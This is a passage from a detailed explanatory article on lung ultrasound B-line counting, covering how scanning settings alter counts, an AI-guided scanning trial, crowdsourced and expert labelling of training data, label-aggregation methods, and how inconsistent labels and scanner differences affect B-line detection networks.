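| 4-second clip instead of 2-second | +1.2 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
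| 7-second clip instead of 2-second | +2.9 | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| Curvilinear probe instead of phased array | −1.7 | −1.9 to −1.5 |
| 19 cm depth instead of 10 cm | +0.03 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Upper lateral zone instead of upper medial | +1.35 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Lower medial zone instead of upper medial | −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.2 |
| Lower lateral zone instead of upper medial | +2.6 | 2.3 to 2.9 |
| Experienced reader instead of novice | −1.1 | −1.3 to −0.8 |

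The readers agreed well on whether a clip contained three or more B-lines, with kappas between 0.70 and 0.81 depending on the chest zone. But they all saw the same clips, so these figures measure only differences in reading. The readers would still agree perfectly if all four called a two-second clip negative and the seven-second version positive. Experience did not improve agreement, with kappas of 0.73 to 0.83 for the two novices and 0.63 to 0.80 for the two experienced readers.

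Clip length had the largest effect. The short clips are the opening seconds of the long ones, so the comparison isolates length. At 20 breaths a minute, one breath lasts three seconds, so a two-second clip misses part of it, and which B-lines the clip shows may depend on when the operator started recording. A seven-second clip covers two full breaths, during which more of the lung surface slides past the probe. Yet readers usually call a zone positive at three B-lines, whatever the length of the clip. Pivetta and colleagues warn that long recordings could produce false positives and short ones false negatives.

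A curvilinear probe has a curved face and a wide view, while a phased array has a small flat face that fits between the ribs, which makes it popular for scanning the heart. The Turin study did not test which probe's count was better for diagnosing heart failure. Depth made no difference on average, which somewhat eases Demi and colleagues' concern about depth settings. The lateral zones showed more B-lines than the upper medial ones, which the researchers attribute to the patients' half-lying position.

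These shifts add up. If one doctor scans a patient for two seconds per zone with a curvilinear probe and the next scans for seven seconds with a phased array, the second would count 4.6 more B-lines per zone, according to the Turin estimates, even if the lung had not changed. Over two zones, that difference exceeds the rise of six that Nazarian and colleagues take as a sign of fluid building up.

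Even so, probe, depth, clip length and zone together explained only about 8% of the variance in counts within patients (the standard deviation fell from 7.7 to 7.4). Much of the rest probably reflects uneven disease across the chest and differences between readers. A hospital that standardizes the probe and clip length would remove a systematic bias, but counts from single clips would still vary widely.

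### Gain, focus, dynamic range and angle

Operators can also adjust gain, focus and harmonics. Gain is how much the machine amplifies the echoes, and most machines let the operator raise it separately for echoes from deeper in the body. Focus is the depth at which the beam is narrowest. With harmonics switched on, the machine builds the image from echoes at a multiple of the frequency it sent out.

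Matthias, Panebianco and colleagues (2020) first looked at how doctors in a Philadelphia emergency department set these controls, in *Effect of Machine Settings on Ultrasound Assessment of B-lines*. In 174 examinations, the focus was on average 6.1 cm below the pleural line, harmonics were on in 87%, and the machine was on its heart preset in half.

One of the researchers then recorded pairs of ten-second clips from 20 breathless patients without moving the probe between clips. The first setup matched the department's usual settings. The second had the focus on the pleural line, harmonics off and higher gain in the deeper half of the image. Fourteen experienced readers compared the clips. With the curvilinear probe, they saw more B-lines under the adjusted settings in 74% of ratings and under the usual settings in 2%. With the phased array, the figures were 56% and 6%.

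Patients had to show at least three B-lines under the adjusted settings to enter the study, which somewhat favoured those settings. The researchers also changed three controls at once, so it's unclear which mattered most. Seeing more B-lines does not necessarily make the scan more accurate. Matthias and colleagues acknowledge that clearer images could lead doctors to overcount, since earlier researchers developed their scoring methods without clearly defined machine settings. *The Mechanisms Underlying Vertical Artifacts in Lung Ultrasound* likewise advises against a deep focus and against spatial compounding, in which the machine blends images taken from several angles.

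Dynamic range is the span between the strongest and weakest echoes that the machine displays as different shades of grey. Decibels are logarithmic, so a 60 dB range covers an amplitude ratio of 1,000 to 1, and a 102 dB range covers about 126,000 to 1. Stripes too faint to appear at 60 dB become visible at 102 dB.

In *To B or not to B-lines*, an editorial about the LESSON study, Gonzalez, Bacariza and Leote (2024) give an example in which raising one setting from 60 dB to 102 dB increases the number of B-lines from two to four, which would change the region from negative to positive. The example comes from *Impact of ultrasound settings on B-lines*, for which Leote, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) held a probe still on 29 ventilated patients over three breathing cycles and had three clinicians count B-lines under different settings. The average effect was smaller, and Gonzalez and colleagues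 describe the overall influence of settings in these patients as mild, although a wider dynamic range significantly increased the count. In earlier laboratory tests on an artificial target, most settings changed the brightness of the B-lines but not their number.

The editorial recommends using a dynamic range of 60 to 84 dB and a depth of 10 to 12 cm, and setting the focus at the pleura. In Philadelphia, Matthias and colleagues had recorded all their clips at 130 dB and a depth of 16 cm, so even researchers who study scanner settings don't share a standard.

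Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that settings could add 15–30% to LESSON's 20% tolerance, and inexperience another 10–20%, for a total of 45–70%. Adding the figures is probably too pessimistic. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 27–41%. That would still be a large error for a doctor judging whether a patient has improved over a few days.

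The angle of the probe also affects the image, because a smooth surface reflects the most sound back to the probe when the beam hits it at a right angle. Matthias and colleagues tilted the probe until the pleural line looked brightest and sharpest, then kept it there, so their results do not show how much the count changes with angle.

A program that reads clips can at least reject some unsuitable ones. Innolitics, which republishes US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records, describes a B-line detector called BlineSlide that returns "Cannot Evaluate" for clips that come from a linear probe, have fewer than 18 frames per second, or last less than 2.6 or more than 7.8 seconds. One accepted clip can still be three times as long as another. Correcting the angle requires software that works while the operator is scanning.

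### How guidance software works

Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts*, tested such a program, called Lung Guidance. For each of eight chest zones, it shows the operator where to place the probe and what a good image looks like. A neural network assigns the pixels of the live image to structures such as the pleural line, rib shadows and A-lines. The program converts measurements of these areas into a quality score from 0 to 100%, which changes as the operator moves the probe. When the score reaches a set threshold, the program starts recording automatically.

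The software also records when it detects B-lines that stay on the screen for more than half a second. An operator who can't get a good image within 60 seconds can save the best clip so far.

The software also depends on human judgement, because sonographers and physicians outlined structures in about 20,000 frames from roughly 1,000 patients to train its network. In six of the eight zones, the quality score depends partly on A-lines, which tend to disappear as B-lines multiply and merge. A badly diseased lung may therefore score lower than a healthy one even when the operator holds the probe equally well, although the separate trigger for B-lines should partly offset this.

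The program saved clips of four to six seconds when a recording met the quality threshold, but a "best so far" clip from those six zones lasted only two seconds. If the Turin estimates apply, the shorter clips alone would reduce the number of B-lines seen in the zones that were hardest to scan.

### A trial of image quality

The trial ran at four sites between July and December 2023 and included 176 adults with shortness of breath. Each had two examinations, one by a health professional using the program and one by a lung ultrasound expert without it. A masked panel of five experts judged 173 of the 176 guided examinations (98.3%) to be of diagnostic quality. The difference from the experts' examinations was 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 5.0).

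Four of the 21 "nonexperts" who used the program were physicians with previous lung ultrasound experience, and they performed 38 of the 176 guided scans, according to the supplement by Baloescu and colleagues. The others were 12 nurses, three medical assistants, a phlebotomist and a pharmacy technician. Their inclusion of experienced physicians hardly affects the main result, because even if all three inadequate examinations came from the other 17 operators, those operators' success rate would be 135 out of 138, or 97.8%.

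A bigger limitation is that no beginner in the trial scanned without the software. The non-physician operators each attended a 30-minute presentation and had two and a half hours of supervised practice. After that training, they might have recorded usable clips even without the software, so the trial doesn't show how much it contributed.

In an interview for AuntMinnie's *AI guidance leads to better LUS image acquisition by novice users*, Baloescu said that the guided operators recorded better clips than the experts in the left lower front zone, where the heart gets in the way. The software may therefore be of real benefit. But guided scans were slow, taking physicians an average of 10.8 minutes and the other operators 18.

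The trial's main outcome was image quality, which does not show whether two operators obtain the same finding. A nurse's clip with two B-lines and an expert's clip with three can both be of excellent quality, but the zone would be negative on the first and positive on the second. Because each patient had two separate scans, researchers could have the same panel grade the findings in both and calculate how often the grades match. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of AI guidance for bedside ultrasound, notes that most studies in this area use experts' judgement of image adequacy as their endpoint.

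### From the trial to the clinic

GE HealthCare launched Lung Guidance on its handheld Vscan Air scanner in November 2026, having acquired the software's developer, Caption Health, in 2023. Pennic (2026), in *GE HealthCare Expands Vscan Air with Lung Guidance and AutoAS*, reports that the FDA has cleared the software. She gives success rates of 95.2% for non-experts and 96.8% for experts, again for diagnostic-quality examinations.

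According to GE HealthCare's support page for *Lung Guidance*, the software guides users to reference points in the eight zones "rather than the entire lung", and a qualified physician must interpret the images. The software uses five-second clips, which should remove much of the variation that had the largest effect in Turin.

Reference points may be enough to detect widespread fluid, but a small consolidation can lie between them. The Karachi study allows a rough estimate of the benefit of better scanning, although it examined children and GE HealthCare's product is only for patients older than 21. The two examinations disagreed in 36 of 231 children, and the expert traced 14 of these differences to the recording. If guidance had prevented all 14, raw agreement would have risen from 84% to 90%, or to 88% if it had prevented only the eight caused by poor technique.

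## Labelling a training set in Boston with six experts and 426 app users

Most classifiers learn from one label per clip, so when readers disagree, someone has to turn their answers into a single label. Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this with both experts and users of a phone app in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, and reported how well each group matched the resulting labels.

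The researchers collected 2,384 six-second clips from 203 patients in the emergency department of Brigham and Women's Hospital. Labellers put each clip into one of three categories according to the most severe finding anywhere in it: normal, discrete B-lines (even a single one) or confluent B-lines. The six experts were four emergency doctors with advanced ultrasound training, a radiologist and a sonographer. After a 30-minute session on the app and the categories, each expert labelled 393 clips, which took 1.7 hours on average. The researchers used 195 of these clips to train the app users and the other 198, from different patients, to test them.

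### Experts compared with their own majority

The reference label for each clip was the answer with the most expert votes, and the researchers broke ties at random. All six experts agreed on only 104 of the 198 test clips (52.5%). On 24 clips, no answer got more than three votes.

Individual experts matched the reference label on 77.2% to 90.9% of the test clips, with an average of 85.0%. These figures are inflated because each expert's own vote helped to set the label. If the other five experts split three to two, an expert who sides with the two creates a 3–3 tie, and the random tie-break makes that expert's answer correct half the time. Judged by the other five alone, the same answer would always be wrong. The effect can be large. Six people who answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins would each match the group's majority label 66% of the time, but the majority of the other five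 only 50% of the time.

Duggan and colleagues therefore also ran a leave-one-out comparison, which compared each expert with the majority of the other five. The experts' average fell to 80.8%. Nearly all of that drop came from removing their own votes. Five votes also give a noisier standard than six, but this can explain little of the drop, because the app users, who had no vote in either standard, fell only from 87.9% to 87.4%.

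A leave-one-out comparison requires a dataset that preserves each reader's separate answers. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used the same method and kept 78 of 716 cases, partly because the researchers had to reconstruct the three dermatologists' separate answers from the public data.

### How the app users worked

The app, DiagnosUs, belongs to the company Centaur Labs and lets users compete for cash prizes by labelling medical data. Anyone with an iPhone could join. In eight days, 426 users gave 99,238 opinions on the clips. If a clip already had a label, the app showed users that label after they answered. The researchers counted an opinion only if the user had matched the label on at least 80% of their last 50 labelled clips, which left 34,363 opinions from 114 users. The prizes came to $1,100, or about three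 cents per counted opinion.

Of the 114 users, 60 reported medical experience, and users with such experience supplied 65% of the counted opinions. Duggan and colleagues suggest that "semiskilled labelers" may be a better description of the group than a crowd of laypeople.

On the leave-one-out standard, the crowd scored 87.4% and the experts 80.8%, but this compares a group's vote with the opinions of single experts. Voting cancels out individual mistakes, and each test clip had about 41 counted opinions, when seven were enough to get close to the maximum score. The majority vote of a second expert panel would have been a fairer comparison.

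After about 75 test clips, individual users matched the six experts' labels 80–81% of the time. This was about as good as the experts' leave-one-out figure of 80.8%, although users who stayed that long may have been unusually good. Duggan and colleagues conclude that users generally remained below the average expert, but that is true only against the experts' inflated figure of 85.0%.

### How normal clips raised the score

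The crowd did well overall because most of the test clips showed no B-lines. The results in this table use the labels from all six experts.

| Expert label | Clips | Crowd match | Average expert match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All clips | 198 | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| Average of the three categories | | 76.1% | 78.2% |

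The crowd matched 137 normal clips, 18 discrete and 19 confluent, or 174 of 198 (87.9%). Someone who answered "no B-lines" every time would have scored 69.7%. The crowd's match rate was 7.8 percentage points higher than the average expert's on normal clips and 13.9 points lower on discrete B-lines. The crowd therefore does better overall only if there are at least 1.8 normal clips for every clip with discrete B-lines, and the test set had 3.8. If 20% of the clips had been normal, 50% discrete and 30% confluent, the same match rates would have given the crowd 69% and the experts 74%.

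The crowd's disadvantage on discrete B-lines may be smaller than it looks. The experts' 63.9% was measured against a majority that included their own votes, which matter most on contested clips. On the leave-one-out standard, the average across the three categories was 76.9% for the crowd and 71.2% for the experts. With only 36 clips, the difference on discrete B-lines was also not statistically significant (P = 0.09), so the study doesn't establish that app users are worse than experts at classifying them. But this crowd's labels would still differ from the expert majority on about half of those clips.

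The scoring system could also reinforce shared mistakes. The remaining 1,991 clips, which experts had not labelled, each received a crowd label once one answer led by three votes or the clip had 15 opinions. The app then used that label to correct and score other users. By the end of the contest, feedback was based on crowd labels for about ten times as many clips as expert labels. If the leading users shared a habit, such as ignoring faint B-lines, the app would have taught it to others and rewarded them for it.

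The level of agreement within the crowd may be more useful than its majority label. When at least 80% of the opinions on a clip agreed, the crowd's label matched the experts' 96% of the time. Duggan and colleagues suggest accepting these labels and sending only contested clips to experts. This would save a lot of expert time, but the experts tended to disagree on the same clips as the crowd. If a single expert labels each contested clip, the dataset will no longer show the disagreement, even though it remains unresolved.

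In a follow-up study, *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-line Segmentation* (Jin, Duggan and colleagues, 2023), users drew a line along each B-line in still frames. All 200 test frames came from clips in which experts had seen B-lines, so the results depended less on normal lungs. For each frame, the researchers combined five opinions from the users with the best records, and they used a leave-one-out standard from five experts. The mean squared error in the number of B-lines was 0.239 for the crowd and 0.308 for the average expert, a typical error of about half a B-line in both cases. As before, the crowd's combined answer was compared with the answers of individual experts. Everyone was also told to draw confluent B-lines as one line, which made counting easier.

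Several of the researchers had a financial interest in these results. According to the disclosures in the preprint of the first study, *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2023), Jin worked for Centaur Labs, Erik Duhaime was its chief executive, and Chanel Fischetti was a former employee. All three held equity in the company. Jin was also one of three people who did the statistical analysis. The team published the weak result for discrete B-lines, but the abstract leads with the overall match, the figure raised most by the number of normal clips.

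### Five ways to turn a 4–2 vote into a label

If four of six readers see B-lines in a clip and two see none, the clip's label depends on how many of the six the researchers ask and how they combine the answers.

| Method | Result for the clip |
|---|---|
| One reader, picked at random | "B-lines" with 67% probability, "none" with 33% |
| Two readers, disagreements discarded | "B-lines" 40%, "none" 7%, clip discarded 53% |
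| Two readers, a third breaks ties | "B-lines" 80%, "none" 20% |
| Majority of all six | "B-lines" |
| Votes weighted by reliability | Either answer, depending on who voted for it |
| Soft label | 67% "B-lines", 33% "none" |

Having a single reader label each clip is the cheapest option, but the resulting dataset doesn't show whether other readers would have disagreed. If several readers divide the clips among themselves, each reader's habits affect a different part of the data.

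Using two readers at least reveals some disagreements. They can discuss these until they reach a consensus, but the more senior or more stubborn reader may prevail. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* looked for evidence that the most senior colleague can always give the right answer. Because the data were anonymous, the researchers could only test this indirectly, by checking whether models that did well on data from the original hospital also did well elsewhere. The correlation was only 0.51. This is weak evidence against relying on seniority, since models can fail in a new hospital for many other reasons.

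A majority vote makes the label less dependent on any one reader. But it gives a clip with a 4–2 vote the same label as a clip with a 6–0 vote, and it counts every reader's vote equally, even if the reader is careless.

**Weighted votes** address the second of these problems. The classic method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate the error rates of people recording patient data when nobody knew the true answers. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, describe a simplified version in which each reader has a single probability p of being right. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the clip contains B-lines are

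odds = (product of p/(1 − p) over readers who answered "B-lines") / (product of p/(1 − p) over readers who answered "none")

If every reader is right 85% of the time, each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.85/0.15, or 5.67. The two "none" votes cancel two of the four "B-lines" votes, so the odds of B-lines are 5.67², or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. If instead the four readers who voted "B-lines" are right 60% of the time and the two who voted "none" are right 90% of the time, the odds are 1.5⁴/9², or about 1 to 16, and the probability of B-lines is only 6%.

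The computer has to estimate each reader's reliability from the votes. It starts with provisional labels, for example from a majority vote, and calculates how often each reader matches them. It then uses these rates to reweight the votes and get new labels, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. Dawid and Skene's full version estimates separate error rates for each true category, so it can allow for a reader who calls too many B-lines confluent.

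Gao and Zhou show that this method can succeed where a majority vote fails, such as when most labellers are guessing. But it is more sensitive to wrong assumptions. It relies on the assumptions that readers' errors are independent and that each reader is equally reliable on every clip. The second did not hold in Boston, where the experts did much worse on discrete B-lines than on normal clips. If readers who are right 85% of the time overall are right only 60% of the time on borderline clips, the probability in the first example falls from 97% to 69%.

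The method also cannot detect an error that most readers share, because it would rate those readers as reliable and mark down the ones who were right. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which applies the method to AI systems reading administrative texts, notes that without a separate reference it recovers the readers' consensus at best. The Boston filter was similar but cruder, giving each opinion a weight of one or zero, though it could check users against some expert labels.

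**Soft labels** record each answer's share of the votes rather than only the majority answer. With the usual loss function, a network trained on a hard "B-lines" label does best by giving B-lines a probability of 100%, while one trained on the soft label does best at 67%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) finds that when annotators genuinely disagree, voted labels systematically overstate the probability of the majority answer.

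Soft labels seem the best choice for borderline clips, but they need several opinions per clip, and six are not many. If readers in general were evenly divided on a clip, a panel of six would split 4–2 or more unevenly 69% of the time. The 67% estimates the share of readers who would report B-lines, not the probability that the patient has fluid in the lungs.

### How researchers label lung ultrasound now

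*Artificial intelligence for lung ultrasound interpretation* (López-Canay, Fernández-Villar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies of programs that locate findings in lung ultrasound images. Its table of labelling methods mentions neither reliability weights nor soft labels. Pairs of experts most often did the labelling, but two studies relied on a single expert for all their labels. In a Canadian study, a medical student and a family medicine resident labelled the clips, and two experts checked the labels and resolved discrepancies. A Slovak team had 80 trained volunteers draw boxes around structures in the images.

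In two of the Chinese studies, two readers labelled every image independently, and the researchers discarded the images on which the readers disagreed. This produces clean labels, but it also removes the hard cases from the test. If Duggan and colleagues had kept only the clips on which all six experts agreed, every expert would have scored 100%. One of the two Chinese classifiers reached a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, but these figures are little guide to how it would handle the discarded images.

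In their quality assessment, López-Canay and colleagues rated 22 of the 24 studies favourably on labels and reference standards. These included single-expert studies and one for which their table lists no labelling method. A favourable rating is therefore weak evidence that different readers would have given the same labels.

More recent studies used similar labelling methods. In *AI Enhances Lung Ultrasound Interpretation Across Clinicians with Varying Expertise Levels*, two experts labelled each scan independently and a third broke ties. For *Hierarchy-Aware and Anatomy-Guided Learning for Lung Ultrasound Video Classification* (2026), four doctors divided the videos so only one marked the pleural line in each, with help from software that drew the outlines. Lung ultrasound has no labelling standard, and *Data annotation and its evaluation in artificial intelligence-based anatomy recognition*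 reports no consensus on how to combine experts' markings in ultrasound-guided anaesthesia either.

A public dataset from Uganda shows how disagreement can go unseen even when researchers check labels carefully. In *Lung Ultrasound Imaging Dataset for Accurate Detection and Localization*, Okila, Katumba and colleagues (2025) started with 458 images containing vertical artefacts and excluded 57 that had low resolution or unclear artefacts. They outlined the artefacts in consultation with radiologists. A second expert radiologist then reviewed the outlines, and the team settled discrepancies by consensus.

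Okila and colleagues write that this approach "minimized inter-observer variability", but they don't report how often the reviewer disagreed. A reviewer who sees someone else's outlines may also accept borderline ones they would not have drawn. The researchers acknowledge that their selected still images are an idealised version of lung ultrasound.

In *Computer vision-based support system for B-line detection in lung ultrasound*, López-Canay, Casal-Guisande and colleagues (2026) used 331 of these labelled images to train and test a B-line detector. The detector found 41 of the 51 B-lines that the Ugandan team had outlined in the 34 test images. It also marked five that the team had not outlined. The researchers had to count those five as false alarms, although another radiologist might have outlined some of them.

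## A B-line detector that agreed best with the expert who labelled its data

In *Deep Learning for Detection and Localization of B-Lines in Lung Ultrasound*, Lucassen, Jafari and colleagues (2023) trained and compared B-line detectors on BEDLUS, a public dataset of videos that also came from the emergency department of Brigham and Women's Hospital. One expert made most of the detailed labels, and the researchers checked how well the resulting detector agreed with a second expert.

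The dataset contains 1,419 videos of about six seconds from 113 patients with flu-like symptoms. Two experts decided together whether each video showed at least one B-line, and 719 did. One of them, Duggan, who also led the crowdsourcing study, then went through every fourth frame of those 719 and clicked where each B-line leaves the pleural line. This produced 15,755 points on 10,371 frames.

Lucassen and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on these labels. Clip networks took 16 consecutive frames and frame networks took one, and both gave a probability that B-lines were present. Localisation networks marked the points where B-lines began. The researchers tested them on patients whose data had not been used in training. The best clip network had an AUC of 0.955, which means that a randomly chosen video with B-lines had a 95.5% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly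 chosen video without them. The best frame and localisation networks both reached 0.930. Having information about movement probably helps clip networks detect B-lines, because B-lines slide with the lung as the patient breathes.

### Two experts and one detector

A high AUC shows that a network can sort videos into the experts' two groups. Finding the individual B-lines is harder, and here the choice of expert starts to matter. Lucassen and colleagues counted a predicted point as correct if it lay within 5 mm of a point that the expert had marked. Precision is the share of predicted points that are correct, and recall is the share of the expert's points that the network found. The F1 score combines them:

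F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across all test videos with B-lines, the best localisation network had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.70, so its F1 was 0.65. F1 ignores places that neither side marked, which is sensible because they make up nearly the whole image. It can also compare two people, because switching which one is the reference swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 the same. If two experts each mark 100 points and 63 match, F1 is 0.63.

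To make that comparison, the second expert marked two randomly chosen B-line videos from each test patient.

| Comparison on the same videos | F1 |
|---|---|
| The two experts with each other | 0.63 |
| Detector with the expert who labelled its training data | 0.63 |
| Detector with the second expert | 0.57 |

Lucassen and colleagues think that the detector agreed less with the second expert because it was not trained on that expert's labels. This is plausible, but the test set had only 23 patients, too few for a difference of 0.06 to establish it. The second expert therefore marked at most 46 videos, which would contain about 1,000 points at the dataset's average of 22 per video, but many of the points are the same B-line marked again a few frames later.

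Treating each patient as one observation is safer. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference, but if the difference varied between patients with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.12. With a standard deviation of 0.20, it would run from −0.03 to 0.15.

The second expert may also have marked B-lines less consistently, which would lower any reader's or detector's agreement with that expert. Researchers could check this by training another detector on the second expert's marks and seeing whether it agrees better with the second expert than with the first.

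Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues (2019), in *The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training*, ran this kind of test on brain scans. Two raters outlined multiple sclerosis lesions on 21 MRI scans, and the researchers trained the same type of network separately on each rater's outlines. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is F1 calculated over the small volume elements of the scan. The two raters' outlines scored 0.73 against each other. Each network scored 0.82 against the rater whose outlines it was trained on, but 0.74 or 0.72 against the other rater. Both networks showed this pattern, so one careless rater cannot explain it. The result makes Lucassen and colleagues' explanation more believable, although outlining lesions on MRI is a different task from finding B-lines.

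### What training does with inconsistent labels

Networks that output a probability are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss. If p is the network's probability of "yes", the loss for an image is −ln p when the label is "yes" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "no". When p is 0.99, the loss is 0.01 if the label is "yes" and 4.6 if it is "no".

Suppose the training set contains many images that are practically alike, and that a share q of them have the label "yes". The average loss on these images is

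L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is (p − q) / [p(1 − p)], which is negative when p is below q and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at p = q. If 70% of the labels are "yes", the loss is 0.61 at p = 0.7, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. Training therefore moves the output towards the share of labellers who would say "yes" to such an image. This doesn't require several labels per image, because the network averages over similar images.

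The BEDLUS clip and frame networks used this loss. The localisation networks used a different loss that gave extra weight to the few pixels near a marked point, so their outputs can't be read as the share of labellers who would mark that spot. But they were also trained to match one expert's marks.

**Random slips** average out in training. If a labeller has a clear standard but mislabels a random 10% of images, "yes" is the label on 90% of the images that meet the standard and 10% of those that don't. The outputs of a network trained on these labels approach 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. With a cutoff of 0.5, the network applies the labeller's standard correctly to every image, while the labeller does so on only 90%.

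Something similar may have happened in *Event-Level Identification of Sleep Apnea Using FMCW Radar*, where a model trained on physicians' labels was sometimes closer to the true values than the labels were.

A labeller's habits do not average out as the dataset grows. If the labeller always counts a streak that fades halfway down the screen as a B-line, every such image has the label "yes", and more data from the same labeller only increases the network's confidence in that label.

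Many errors are in between, because people make them more often on difficult images. Suppose one reader misses 40% of faint B-lines and another misses 60%. A network trained on the first reader's labels gives images with faint B-lines a probability of 0.6 and classifies them all as positive, while one trained on the second reader's labels gives them 0.4 and classifies them all as negative. The two networks give opposite results on every such image, even though the readers differ only moderately.

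Shwartzman and colleagues observed this kind of amplification. The less experienced rater marked a smaller total lesion volume than the other rater in 15 of the 21 brains. The network trained on the less experienced rater's outlines gave a smaller volume than the network trained on the other rater's outlines in 20 of the 21.

Researchers disagree about whether agreement between experts limits how well a model can score, and the same reasoning helps answer this. *BPD-Neo* (2025), which presents an MRI dataset of newborn babies' lungs and windpipes, treats this agreement as an upper bound. *Beyond Benchmarks of IUGC* (2026), about ultrasound measurements during labour, argues that it is not a strict bound, because training on many labels reduces random variation between observers. The brain scans support the second view, since the raters agreed with each other at 0.73 and the networks reached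 0.82 with their own raters. A model's score against one expert is limited by how consistently that expert marks. Nobody measured that consistency for BEDLUS, so its detector's 0.63 could be close to the limit or well below it.

In practice, averaging takes a lot of data. A network with millions of adjustable numbers can memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, reviewed 60 papers on the problem. They cite one experiment in which randomly changing 2% of the labels significantly affected accuracy on chest X-rays, and another in which having 10% of the labels wrong greatly increased the error on new cases. They also note that researchers who add artificial errors rarely make them depend on the image, though that would be the most realistic test.

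BEDLUS has more than 10,000 marked frames, but only 90 patients were available for training. If the expert overlooked a B-line in one frame, they may well have overlooked it in the next marked frame too.

Labelling the same images again can improve a classifier more than collecting new ones. In *On Modelling Label Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Girgis and colleagues, 2019), a cardiologist with 30 years' experience graded the image quality of heart ultrasound recordings in four categories. Two months later, the cardiologist regraded 5,151 of them and gave 47.4% a different grade, nearly always a neighbouring one. A standard model trained on both sets of grades was 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the same model trained on either set alone. Adding more than 9,000 recordings with a single grade each did not clearly improve that model. The second round of grading took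 four days. However, the test was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it matched either of the cardiologist's two grades.

### Two hospitals with different thresholds

Labelling habits are harder to detect when they coincide with something visible in the image. Suppose two hospitals with similar patients but different scanners each contribute 1,000 clips to a classifier's training set. Readers at hospital A require three B-lines to call a clip positive, while readers at hospital B require two.

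| B-lines in the clip | Clips from each hospital | Label at hospital A | Label at hospital B | Positive labels overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 600 | Negative | Negative | 0% |
| 2 | 100 | Negative | Positive | 50% |
| 3 or more | 300 | Positive | Positive | 100% |

If the network can't distinguish the scanners, its loss on clips with two B-lines is lowest when it outputs 0.5 for each. The loss is then 0.69 per clip, and either answer matches only half of these clips' labels. The network therefore matches 95% of all labels.

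But the scanners' images may differ in grain, contrast or shape. The network can then lower its loss almost to zero by giving clips with two B-lines a low probability when they come from scanner A and a high one when they come from scanner B. It then matches nearly 100% of the labels, including those of new patients from either hospital, so it is the better classifier by the usual measures.

Now hospital A buys scanner B. If the network relies entirely on the scanner, hospital A's clips with two B-lines change from negative to positive, and the share of positive clips rises from 30% to 40% although the patients are the same. Recording the same patients on both scanners would have revealed the problem, but a random split of the pooled data would not, because each hospital's test clips would all have come from its own scanner.

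There is good evidence that networks can detect which machine an image came from. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested five general-purpose networks for microscope slides of tissue. When the researchers plotted the networks' internal descriptions of the slides, four of the five visibly grouped them by scanner rather than by specimen. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that the medical centre an image came from influenced every model tested.

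*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) rightly cautions that such information is only a precondition for a shortcut and doesn't prove that a network uses it. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) documents networks using a different cue in ultrasound. When outlining organs in fetal scans, they relied partly on the measuring marks and text that sonographers had placed on the images. The networks' outlines changed as a sonographer added marks to a frozen picture, although the anatomy was the same.

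In *Rethinking Generalization*, Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a network cannot easily recognise where a scan came from. They pooled brain MRI scans from six multiple sclerosis trials, with 390 patients from each. Each trial had used about 80 scanners, and the researchers had processed all the images in the same way, so scans from different trials looked nearly identical. Trained annotators had corrected outlines drawn by software, and the researchers believe that different versions of the software caused most of the differences in labelling.

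A network trained on scans from all six trials, without information about which trial each scan came from, did worse in five of the trials than networks trained on each of those trials alone. It had six times as much data, but the labels conflicted. When the researchers gave the network the trial each scan came from, it did better than the single-trial networks in all six.

In a further experiment, they enlarged the lesion labels only for patients whose scans showed a certain type of active lesion. An ordinary network did not learn this rule well, and its Dice score for patients without active lesions was 0.66. A version designed to adapt its outlines to the whole scan did much better, scoring 0.76 for the same patients. So a network can learn to link a labelling habit to a cue in the image, but whether it does depends on its design and on how easy the cue is to find. Active lesions can be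 tiny, while a scanner's grain and contrast affect the whole image and may be easier to learn.

These results also make tests at new hospitals and on other scanners harder to interpret. If a classifier scores lower there, the images may be different, or the local readers may have labelled similar images differently. Having the original readers label the new images too would help to distinguish these explanations. All BEDLUS videos came from one hospital and from curvilinear probes made by one manufacturer, so its detector could not have learned to link a labelling habit to a make of scanner. For the same reason, its results don't show how it would perform elsewhere.

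### Eleven consultants and eleven models

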